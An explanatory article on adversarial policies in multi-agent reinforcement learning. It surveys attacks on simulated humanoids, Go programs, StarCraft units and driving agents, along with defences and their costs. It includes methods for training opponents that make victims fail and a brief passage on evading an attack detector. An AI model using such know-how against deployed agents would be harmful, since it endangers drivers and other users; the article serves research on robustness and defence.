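A developer can also make the re-attack part of training. The code repository *better adversarial defenses* does this in You Shall Not Pass by training the adversary and the runner in alternating bursts that grow exponentially longer. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) did something similar in Go, alternating between training the victim and the adversary for nine rounds. The final victim beat all the adversaries it had faced. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the victim, won 81 per cent of games against it when the victim searched 512 positions per move.

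The nine rounds made the victim harder to beat than the original program at high levels of search. The project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*, reports that the new adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the victim searched 4,096 positions per move. The robots have no equivalent of this search, because their networks choose each movement directly and do not look ahead.

A successful re-attack proves that a weakness remains, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker used the wrong settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) showed this in attacks on single agents. It trained six defences and ran 432 versions of one attack against them, each with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. Gleave and colleagues beat their hardened runner with the settings they already had. If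 that attack had failed, they would have needed to search for new settings before concluding that the defence worked.

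## Do broader training methods make victims harder to exploit?

Fine-tuning teaches a victim to beat an existing adversary, but in You Shall Not Pass a newly trained adversary then beat the victim again. A developer can instead change the original training so that the agent meets more varied or stronger opponents before its release. Researchers have tested several such methods, and most made victims harder to exploit. Two also come with proofs, but these rest on assumptions that the simulated robots do not meet.

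### Training against a population

The defence that Czempin and Gleave tested in 2022 trains one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents. The opponents have the same network design and the same objective, and differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the protagonist and train every opponent against it with PPO.
2. Freeze the opponents and train the protagonist against all of them.

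Every agent trains for the same total number of timesteps, so the whole procedure takes $n + 1$ times as many timesteps as training the protagonist alone.

An agent that trains with a single partner can succeed with habits that work only against that partner. Czempin and Gleave conjecture that an agent facing dozens of opponents may find it easier to learn one sound policy than a separate trick for each. They also expect a new adversary to resemble one of the training opponents, because it learns in much the same way. The resemblance is less likely if the attacker uses a different algorithm, and they tested only the original attack.

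The measure of robustness was how long an adversary had to train before it first outperformed its victim. Each setting had five victims trained for 25 million timesteps. Three adversaries were then trained against each victim for up to 50 million timesteps.

In Laser Tag, an adversary outperforms its victim once the adversary's average return rises above zero. Against victims trained by self-play, this took under 15 million timesteps on average. Other victims were trained with 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. Adversaries generally took longer to outperform victims trained with more opponents, although the results were noisy and the improvement shrank as the number of opponents grew. Against victims trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as long as they did against self-play victims.

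This robustness required training 81 agents for 25 million timesteps each, or about 2 billion in total. The developer therefore does 81 times as much training as for a single agent, which roughly doubles the training an attacker needs. The attacker still needs only about 1.5 per cent of the developer's total.

In longer attacks, the adversaries' average return against self-play victims began to fall after 20 million timesteps, while against population-trained victims it kept improving until the adversaries won on average. An attacker can save a copy of the adversary at its best point in training, so the later decline doesn't make self-play the more robust method. The curves are also averages over 15 adversaries, and an attacker needs only one good adversary, which would probably succeed sooner than the average one.

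In Simple Push, which has a channel for useless messages, the protagonist played the aggressor and trained against 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents. An adversary counted as successful once it earned more reward than the protagonist's opponents had at the end of training. This took at least 25 million timesteps of training, as many as the protagonist had, and the adversary's advantage was still small after 50 million. Two opponents protected the protagonist as well as 16 did, so the defence only tripled the computation here.

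Czempin and Gleave suggest that either Simple Push has few distinct strategies or a little variety is enough to make the message channel harmless. The second explanation seems plausible, since two opponents that act the same way but send different messages could teach the protagonist to ignore the messages.

Czempin and Gleave consider the extra computation often tolerable. Developers tend to have more computing power than attackers and can limit how often an outsider plays the agent. The method also gives developers a use for spare computing power, because self-play that has converged usually gains little from more training. It is not yet known how many opponents a humanoid game would require. Czempin and Gleave expect the number to depend more on how many high-level strategies a game has than on how many inputs the agent receives. If every contorted posture on the ground counts as a separate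 strategy, You Shall Not Pass could require a great many opponents.

### Why alternating training can go in circles

A method that takes less compute is to use a single adversary and retrain it and the victim in turn. The victim learns to beat the adversary, then the adversary learns to beat the new victim, and so on. Guo and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to show how this can fail. Each player shows heads or tails, and the victim wins if the coins match. At equilibrium both players show heads half the time.

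Suppose the victim shows heads 40 per cent of the time. The best adversary always shows heads, so the retrained victim always shows heads too. The next adversary always shows tails, the victim switches to tails, and the adversary goes back to heads. From the first retraining onward, whoever trained last wins every round, and neither player gets closer to the equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds of alternating training in four games, including You Shall Not Pass, Pong and StarCraft II. The two players did not settle on a fixed pair of policies in any of the games.

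*Better adversarial defenses* retrained the runner and its adversary in increasingly long bursts and ran into the same problem. Rewards fluctuated when the runner faced only the adversary, and steadied when it also played a frozen regular blocker. With five adversaries and the regular blocker, the runner mostly lost, perhaps because a network of that size could not learn to handle six different opponents. Population training, which Czempin and Gleave tested only in much simpler games, might have the same difficulty here.

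In the matching pennies cycle, each successive version of the victim always shows heads or always shows tails. A player who picks one of these versions at random before each round shows heads half the time, which an opponent can't exploit. For a single policy to learn to do the same, its training has to stop overshooting.

### PATROL and its guarantee

PATROL, an equilibrium-seeking method that Guo and colleagues published in 2023, trains $K$ candidate policies for each player against the strongest opposing candidates. After training, the candidates all play each other, and each player's strongest candidate becomes its final policy.

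Guo and colleagues state that the resulting pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ satisfies

$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) - \epsilon \ \leq\ V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ \leq\ V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) + \epsilon$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where $V$ is player 1's expected reward and $\epsilon$ is the error of the network that estimates it. The right-hand half is the part that matters for defence: no opponent, however strange, can push player 1 more than $\epsilon$ below what it earns against its own training partner. More matches make the estimate better and $\epsilon$ smaller.

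The theorem needs several assumptions, some of which suit the robots better than others:

- The value function must be smooth. This is reasonable, because the robots' policies choose actions partly at random, which blurs the sudden effects of a fall or a collision.
- The learning rate must stay within limits that depend on quantities that change throughout training. In the experiments with the robots, it was simply set to 0.0001.
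- $K$ must be large enough for the strongest candidate to be the strongest of all possible opponents. The experiments used $K = 2$.

The last assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, because if the candidates already include the best possible opponent, an attacker can't train one that is worse for the victim. If there are only two candidate blockers and both run upright, the method could converge without the runner ever facing a blocker on the ground.

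One step of the proof also looks doubtful. It uses an inequality between the current policy and the equilibrium policy, however far apart they are, and justifies it with one that Guo and colleagues derived for a single small update. Such an inequality holds when the value function is concave in the player's policy, but the theorem is meant to cover functions that are not. The evidence for PATROL in the robot games is therefore experimental.

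Those experiments are encouraging. New adversaries did worse against PATROL's agents than the agents' own training partners did, whether they used the original attack or the surrogate-based attack of Wu and colleagues. In You Shall Not Pass, Guo and colleagues also tested the attack that maximises the difference between the two players' values. In one role, it won 71 per cent of matches against PATROL's agent and 77 per cent against the self-play agent. In the other, it won 23 per cent against PATROL's agent and 29 per cent against the self-play agent. The six-point reduction in each role is useful, but it falls far short of making the agents immune to attack.

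PATROL's agents also played better against opponents that were not attacking them. The table shows how often the regular agents released by earlier researchers won, separately for the two roles in each game.

| Game | Regular agent's wins against self-play agents | Regular agent's wins against PATROL agents |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 28% and 38% | 13% and 32% |
| Kick and Defend | 52% and 50% | 12% and 30% |
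| Sumo Humans | 26% and 52% | 14% and 21% |
| Sumo Ants | 25% and 22% | 24% and 21% |
| Pong | 54% and 52% | 48% and 47% |

This is an advantage, because fine-tuning had made victims worse at ordinary play. Training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play, for instance 41.5 hours instead of 24 in You Shall Not Pass.

A perfect version of PATROL would still not guarantee a high win rate. When its two agents played each other in You Shall Not Pass, the agent in one role won 24 per cent of matches and the other won 76 per cent. If those rates are close to the equilibrium, even the most robust possible agent in the weaker role would lose most of the time.

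### A fast attacker and a slow victim

Liu and colleagues stop the overshooting in a different way. They retrain the adversary fully or almost fully after every small update to the victim. The adversary therefore learns on a faster timescale than the victim and stays close to a best response, while the victim gradually stops doing whatever that response exploits.

In matching pennies, suppose the victim shows heads 60 per cent of the time and can change this by one percentage point per update. The adversary always shows tails, so the victim moves to 59 per cent, then 58. Once the victim drops below 50, the adversary switches to heads and the victim turns back. The victim then stays within a point of the 50 per cent equilibrium, whereas full retraining would have made it swing between always showing heads and always showing tails.

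Liu and colleagues compared five training methods in rock-paper-scissors. Only the method with separate timescales reached low exploitability, which came close to zero.

The theorem concerns the victim's worst case. Let $\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_v)$ be minus the reward that victim policy $\pi_v$ can expect against its worst opponent. Over $T$ updates,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_v^t) \ \leq\ \min_{\pi_v} \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_v) + \delta,$$

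so on average the victim comes within $\delta$ of the most robust policy that exists. The guarantee covers the average over training and not the last version, so in the formal algorithm the developer releases a randomly chosen version from the training history.

If the adversary computes an exact best response each time, the number of updates grows with $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error. Exact best responses are impractical to compute in a large game, so a variant that needs less computation has both players take gradient steps, with much larger steps for the adversary. In theory, the victim's step size must then be proportional to $\delta^8$ and the adversary's to $\delta^4$. Halving the permitted error therefore makes the victim's steps 256 times smaller and the adversary's 16 times smaller.

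This result is stronger than PATROL's because it does not require a small set of candidates to contain the best opponent. But it applies to policies stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state, and the number of updates grows with the number of states. A humanoid runner receives 380 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about $10^{114}$ combinations.

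The proof also requires that matches sometimes start in the states that matter later. Robot matches start from ordinary positions, so they almost never start with the opponent lying contorted on the ground. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the situations that adversarial policies exploit.

The method still did well in practice. Liu and colleagues tested it in Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and in the wrestling game RoboSumo. In poker, a large enough gap between the two learning rates worked nearly as well as an exact best response. In RoboSumo, they trained victims for 30 million timesteps, then trained new PPO attackers against them for 20 million. Victims trained with two timescales resisted these attackers better than victims from self-play, from fictitious play (which trains against an average of past opponents) or from adversarial training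 on a single timescale.

The next table gives the attacker's score, counting a draw as half a win. The columns show how often the attacker controls the opponent, and the rows show the level of control the victim trained to resist.

| Victim trained to resist | Attacker controls 30% | Attacker controls 70% | Attacker has full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 30% control | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
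| 70% control | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Full control | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The score of an attacker with full control fell from 0.90 to 0.50, an even match, which is the largest improvement that any of these defences achieved in a robot game. Preparing for full control made victims only slightly worse against weaker attackers, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect should probably prepare for full control. However, the robots in RoboSumo have many legs, and a humanoid can fail in ways that they can't.

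### Defences built for other attacks and other games

Some methods address related problems and apply only partly to adversarial policies. Chen, Tao and Zhang (2023), in *Dynamics Model Based Adversarial Training For Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in four two-player MuJoCo games to resist tampering with their input. Earlier methods of this kind looked for the alteration that does the most damage at the current step, but in a two-player game the worst effects may appear only after the opponent has reacted. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model of the game's dynamics to predict several steps ahead, and used its predictions to find more damaging alterations to train the agents on.

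They report that their agents were both more robust and better at normal play than agents trained with existing methods. This doesn't show that the agents could cope with an adversarial policy, because a defence against tampering usually prepares an agent for small changes to its observations, and a blocker on the ground produces large ones. Looking several steps ahead could still be useful, since a runner that places one foot badly may not fall until later.

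Rational policy gradient, a 2025 method from Lauffer and colleagues, extends adversarial training to games where the players' interests partly or wholly coincide. It keeps adversaries from sabotaging themselves. The adversary trains with a helper agent in a separate copy of the game, and the helper calculates how its own behaviour would change the adversary's next few training steps.

In Overcooked, a cooperative game about two cooks in a small kitchen, a pair of agents trained by self-play earned 240 points together. When an adversary replaced one of them, the score fell to 4.6. The adversary still cooked, but it had learned to walk round the kitchen anticlockwise, while the victim acted as if its partner would go clockwise.

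Lauffer and colleagues also trained new adversaries against their defended agents, in a game where two players earn up to 1 point if they bring coins of the same colour. A self-play agent scored 0.96 against one attack, so a developer who had tried only that attack would have thought the agent safe. It scored only 0.16 against a second attack, which rewards the adversary for being a partner that some other agent could play well with but the victim cannot. An agent trained against this second kind of adversary scored 0.85 against the first attack and 0.84 against the second.

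The method does not change the objective in zero-sum games, but it may still help prevent cycles there. In rock-paper-scissors, the players kept switching shapes until the helper looked more than about eight training steps ahead. They then settled on playing each shape a third of the time.

Sumo's original scoring is not zero-sum, but requiring an adversary to be a best response to some opponent would not exclude the ant that jumps off the arena to force a draw. Against an opponent that always jumps off immediately, every policy earns −1,000 points, so jumping is a best response.

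### What the defences cost

The defences differ in cost and in how thoroughly their designers tested them.

| Defence | Training cost | Ordinary play | New adversary trained against the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population training | $n + 1$ times the timesteps of self-play | Similar to self-play in Simple Push | Yes, for up to twice the victim's training |
| PATROL | About 1.8 times the running time of self-play | Better than self-play | Yes, with three different attacks |
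| Two timescales | Same number of timesteps as self-play | No separate test | Yes, for two-thirds of the victim's training |
| Rational policy gradient | About 3 times slower than the same method without helpers | Better with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked | Yes, with two attacks suited to cooperative games |

All four methods were tested with new attacks on the finished victim, a check that the early studies of retraining mostly skipped. But the tests used different games and attackers of unequal strength. PATROL has the best evidence on humanoids, while two-timescale training gave the largest improvement for the least extra computing, in a game with sturdier bodies. A natural next experiment would be to run both in You Shall Not Pass against the same attackers, with several attack settings.

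Ordinary performance has received too little attention. Czempin and Gleave mention an earlier defence for simulated driving that addressed it by fine-tuning cars against a group of adversaries with an extra term in the objective that kept them close to their original way of driving. Such a term should limit forgetting, but it would also preserve any weakness in the original policy.

### Could the victim detect a strange opponent?

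A developer could monitor the victim for attacks instead of changing its policy. Gleave and colleagues found that adversaries induce activations in the victim's network that rarely occur against a regular opponent. A detector could compute how likely the current activations are and raise an alarm when the likelihood stays low.

False alarms would be a serious problem. In Sumo Humans, unfamiliar regular opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from random play, so the detector would often flag normal opponents as attackers. Attacks are presumably also rare. If one match in a thousand is an attack, and the detector catches 95 per cent of attacks but flags 5 per cent of normal matches, only about 2 per cent of its alarms will be real.

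The victim also needs a better way to play after an alarm. The runner has an unusually good one, because it almost always beats the 2019 adversary when it cannot see its opponent. It could run normally by default and mask its view of the blocker after an alarm. The adversary drops to the ground at the start of the match, so the runner would have time to react.

An attacker who knew about this arrangement could exploit it. A masked runner usually loses to the regular blocker, so the new adversary only needs to look odd enough to trigger the mask and then block the runner. It might hold its arms at a strange angle while staying on its feet.

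The attacker could also try to evade the detector by reducing the adversary's reward whenever the victim's activations look unlikely, using a surrogate if the real detector is unavailable. The attacker could instead use the partial control that Liu and colleagues studied, which keeps the victim's observations closer to normal. This would give a detector less evidence, although a small change in the observations could still change the activations strongly.

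Liu and colleagues also prove that partial control limits how much a detector can infer from the environment's response to the victim's actions. An attacker in control 20 per cent of the time can change the probability of any next state by at most 20 percentage points per step. But over a 500-step match, this attacker would act about 100 times, and a detector that pooled evidence from the whole match might find a pattern that no single step reveals.

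Detection can help even if it never catches an attacker, because an attacker that holds back to avoid detection wins less often. To measure a detector's value, researchers would have to train an adversary against the victim and the detector together, and count how many matches it still wins undetected.

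## Could such opponents threaten deployed agents?

Whether anyone outside a simulator needs these defences depends on how closely real systems resemble the simulated ones. Gleave and colleagues name driving, negotiation and automated trading as areas where adversarial policies could matter. The argument has four premises:

- Deployed agents share their environment with people or machines that somebody else controls.
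- These others can change what the agent observes simply by acting.
- The agent's policy is frozen or changes slowly.
- An attacker can practise against the agent or a close copy of it.

In driving, trading and online games, other parties affect what an agent observes, but their control varies a lot. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker is the only other moving body, and the runner receives the blocker's exact joint positions. A small trader's orders make up a tiny part of the data that a rival's program receives, and a pedestrian is one of many things in a street scene. It is also unclear how often deployed policies stay frozen and how much an attacker can practice against them.

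### How much practice can an attacker get?

Online games suit an attacker best because anyone can play, matches cost little and results are immediate. Czempin and Gleave suggest that developers put the agent behind an interface that limits how many timesteps an outsider can play. At ten timesteps per second, the 20 million timesteps used to train each robot adversary would take 23 days instead of eight hours. At one per second, they would take 231 days. An attacker with 50 accounts could cut that to under five days, so the limit has to apply to people rather than accounts.

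Rate limits also make other defences more useful. If population training doubles the practice an attacker needs, a rate limit means the attacker must wait twice as long. Czempin and Gleave expect population training to stop many poorly resourced attackers, but probably not a nation-state.

An attacker who wants to learn how a rival's trading program reacts has to place real orders and bear the losses on them. Many exchanges don't show who placed which order, so the attacker would also struggle to separate the victim's reactions from everyone else's. Old market data doesn't solve the problem, because it contains no reactions to orders that the attacker never placed. Gleave and colleagues mention trading only as an example and did not attack a trading agent, so the case for a threat to trading agents rests on analogy.

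Practising against the victim is hardest in driving. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained each simulated adversarial car for 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes, or as much as 208 hours of driving. Training runs against the weaker of their two victims averaged between 315 and 800 crashes, depending on the speeds allowed. Nobody could do this on a public road, so an attacker would need a simulator and a copy of the car's software.

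### Do updates protect the agent?

Engineers usually freeze safety-critical systems after validating them. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that retraining and re-evaluating a self-driving car's policy takes years, so operators could not respond quickly to an attack. That may be too pessimistic, because some manufacturers already send software updates to cars on the road. Trading firms and game companies can update their agents even faster, since a faulty update might lose them money or players but would not endanger lives.

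Updates can defeat a known adversary without removing the weakness it exploits, as happened with the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers' project website, reports that their adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting. The same adversary loses to amateurs, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games from the ring-shaped positions that the adversary exploits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* found that the December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 65 per cent of games against it at the same level of search. The developer added more positions, and another retrained adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched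 65,536 positions per move. KataGo has since gained stronger networks based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, as the Go-analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here*. Nobody seems to have published an attack on these networks yet.

### What if the attacker cannot play the victim?

An attacker without access to the victim can train an adversary against a substitute and hope that the adversary also beats the real target. This is called transfer, and it works well in Go. The project's website lists five other superhuman programs that lose to attacks based on rings: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

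All of these programs use convolutional networks, which process the board through small local patches. To test whether this caused the vulnerability, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and it was vulnerable too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely remaining cause. If that is right, an attacker may only need a substitute that learned by self-play, whatever its network architecture. A human expert can also learn the attack and play it by hand.

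The evidence for transfer is weaker in the robot games, since Guo and colleagues' adversary in You Shall Not Pass did much worse against an agent it had not trained against. A posture that topples one runner may depend on details of that runner's network, unlike a ring of stones in Go, which works in many positions. An attack on a physical robot or a car may be practical only if it transfers, because practice against the real target is difficult.

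### Even an ideal driver can be hit

In a zero-sum game, a victim that earns much less than the value of the game must have a weakness. Driving is different because drivers mostly share the goal of arriving without a crash. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for this reason, noting that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving.

Suppose a completed trip is worth 1 point, staying at home is worth 0, and each driver loses 10 points in a crash. An attacker willing to lose 10 points can ram a driver who has done nothing wrong, and the driver can rule this out only by staying at home. But going out is still better if fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a crash. A crash therefore shows a fault in the victim only if a competent driver could have avoided it.

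Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary without this restriction. In the racing simulator TORCS, it learned to drive into the car under test, earning 200 points for a collision and a penalty that grew with the distance between the two cars. The adversary took 22 seconds on average to hit a car with a conventional planning system, and 51 seconds to hit one that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. It also needed about 890 training episodes to learn to hit the second car, compared with 470 for the first. They concluded that the learned driver was more resilient to direct collisions.

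Kuutti and colleagues object that this adversary approached from behind at high speed, so the victim could hardly have avoided the collision and the adversary would be at fault. The times still show which car is harder to hit, but not whether either one made a mistake.

Kuutti and colleagues therefore put their own adversary in front of the victim. It drives along a straight motorway while the victim tries to stay two seconds behind, and it earns more reward as that gap shrinks. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared at most. In the speed range that produced the most crashes, it also had to stay between 12 and 30 metres per second (about 43 to 108 kilometres per hour).

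A rough calculation suggests that a careful driver could avoid these crashes. At 30 metres per second, a two-second gap is 60 metres. Suppose the adversary brakes as hard as it can to 12 metres per second. On the most slippery road in the experiment, the victim can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared, and suppose it also reacts a second late. The gap then shrinks by

$$18 \times 1 + \frac{18^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3.9} - \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 33 \text{ metres},$$

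which leaves 27 metres to spare.

One victim, which had learned by imitating the simulator's standard driver, crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 episodes. The other, which had learned by reinforcement learning, crashed only 16 times in 50,000, always in runs where the adversary could drive faster than 30 metres per second. These totals cover all of the adversaries' training, including failed attempts, so a fully trained adversary would probably cause crashes more often.

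The imitating driver accelerated whenever the gap to the car in front exceeded two seconds, even if that car was already braking. The adversary exploited this by opening a gap, waiting until the victim was accelerating hard towards it, and then braking. This tactic would presumably achieve little against the other driver, so an attacker who needs a substitute for the target should know how the target learned to drive.

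### Making the car more robust without ruining its driving

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, then fine-tuned the imitating driver against several adversaries that kept learning at the same time. The victim minimises

$$L_P = -L_A + \lambda\,\lvert a_P - a_{IL} \rvert,$$

where $L_A$ is the adversary's own loss, $a_P$ is the victim's command to the pedals, and $a_{IL}$ is the command that the original driver would have given. The victim therefore benefits when the adversary does badly but pays a penalty for driving differently from before. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

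After fine-tuning, the researchers trained five new adversaries against each version of the driver, each for 2,500 episodes. The last column below gives the average number of crashes per adversary.

| Fine-tuned against | Average gap in ordinary driving | Crashes in ordinary driving | Crashes against a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original driver) | 2.0 seconds | 0 | 800 |
| One frozen adversary, no penalty | 21.1 seconds | 0 | 0 |
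| One frozen adversary | 3.3 seconds | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary | 2.0 seconds | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 2.0 seconds | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 2.0 seconds | 0 | 320 |

Without the penalty, the driver avoided every crash by staying an average of 585 metres behind the car in front. This would be a perfect defence if driving were a zero-sum game against the adversary, but nobody would want such a car. With the penalty and a frozen adversary, the driver crashed in almost every episode against new adversaries, even more often than before fine-tuning.

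Training against 25 learning adversaries cut crashes by 90 per cent and left ordinary driving almost unchanged. Training against 50 worked less well, possibly because the total number of training episodes was fixed and each adversary got less practice. The best driver still crashed in about 3 per cent of episodes with new adversaries. This is good evidence for a defence in one narrow task, where there was a single lane and the victim controlled only the accelerator and the brake.

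### Can an uninvolved party cause the failure?

A real car shares the road with many drivers who are neither its opponents nor its partners. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, describes an attacker who controls one of these neutral parties. It lists commercial competition as a possible motive, since a rival might want one brand of self-driving car to crash.

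The experiments use small battles in StarCraft II and two tasks in Highway-env, a simplified driving simulator. In the battles, the victims fight an army controlled by the game while the attacker's neutral units move around without attacking them. Both driving tasks include three adversarial cars and two other cars, with three victim cars in the motorway task and one in the intersection task.

| Task | Victims' success without attack | Victims' success under attack |
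|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squad of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

(The drops in the two driving tasks are 88 and 44 percentage points, slightly larger than the 80 and 40 per cent in the paper's introduction.)

The attacker needs no access to the victims' networks, observations, actions or rewards, and does not need to observe the whole scene at each step. It must know the outcome and the state of every victim at the end of each episode. It must also be able to add its own agents, and the other agents' policies must stay fixed. The attack also takes a lot of practice. In the battle between squads of eight marines, training two adversaries took about 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million using an older type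 of reward. On the road, practicing that much again requires a simulator and a copy of the victims.

The results do not show how much of the damage comes from confusing the victims. Three cars driving slowly side by side can delay a car behind them even if its driver is ideal, and the attack counts delay as a failure. The paper neither restricts the adversaries to causing avoidable failures, as Kuutti and colleagues did, nor hides the adversaries from the victims to see whether performance recovers.

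In the StarCraft experiments, at least, the victims may also have been confused, because they had trained only with neutral units that moved at random. Lim and Soh's box-carrying robots were vulnerable after similarly narrow training, so training the victims beside neutral units that travel further would be a simple defence to try. The paper also leaves for future work whether neutral adversaries would work against victims they had not trained against.

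### Has anyone beaten a physical robot this way?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to show a physical robot losing to an opponent trained specifically against it. The closest work concerns competitive play in general. *KlaskTron* (2026) presents an open-source platform for learned agents to play a physical tabletop game. Its agent won one of ten games against a recreational human player. It often chose the right direction and speed for a shot, but its striker missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. The agent had not trained against this player, so the games do not test an adversarial policy, but they show how small physical errors can spoil a learned strategy.

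Other experiments disturb a robot without giving it an opponent. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to make a simulated humanoid fall by altering its sensor readings and motor commands at a few critical moments. They trained the humanoid's policy to withstand these alterations and then ran it on a real Unitree G1, which crossed difficult terrain and followed agile movements more reliably than before. The attacker existed only in the simulator and had direct access to the robot's inputs and outputs, which an opponent would not have.

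Two experiments from 2026 put something misleading in front of real robots:

- In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), printed patterns cut a robot arm's average success on four tabletop tasks from 68.0 to 20.3 per cent. Training the arm's policy against such patterns on the same task brought success back up to 48.5 per cent.
- In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), specially patterned cubes and cylinders misled a Fetch robot that was using a camera on its wrist to reach for an object. The researchers had designed the patterns in simulation, and they worked only slightly less well in the real world.

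These attacks change the scene without tampering with the robot's input channel, so they support the premise that someone who shares a robot's surroundings can mislead it. But a printed pattern has no policy and does not respond to the robot's actions. It also exploits weaknesses in how the robot processes images, whereas the simulated wrestlers and runners receive exact numerical data about their opponent's body.

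That difference makes it hard to predict how an adversarial posture would work on physical robots. A physical runner would have to estimate the blocker's joint positions from its sensors. Errors in those estimates might make a carefully chosen posture ineffective, or they might give the attacker another way to mislead the runner. A useful first test would be to train an adversary in simulation against a policy that already works on a physical robot, then run both on real machines.

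### Finding failures before release

A developer can meet the attack's access requirements much more easily than an attacker can. The developer already has the policy, can freeze it at will, and usually has a simulator. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial policies as a way to find unexpected failures even when nobody intends an attack.

The driving experiments show how useful adversarial testing can be. Kuutti and colleagues first tested each of their two drivers for ten hours in simulation, behind a car that followed scripted manoeuvres, including emergency braking. Neither driver crashed, and the results suggested that the imitating driver was safer. The adversarial tests showed that it was less safe, and the way the adversaries caused crashes pointed directly to the fault in how it responded to large gaps.

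One adversary is not enough for this test. Each training run tended to settle on a single way of causing crashes, and different runs found different ones, so a developer who stops after the first run could fix one fault and miss another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many situations in which a multi-agent policy fails. It is faster than training adversaries because it doesn't train an opponent. However, it searches for bad starting situations, so a developer would still need a trained opponent to find failures that depend on a long series of reactions, such as when an opponent lures a car into accelerating and then brakes in front of it.
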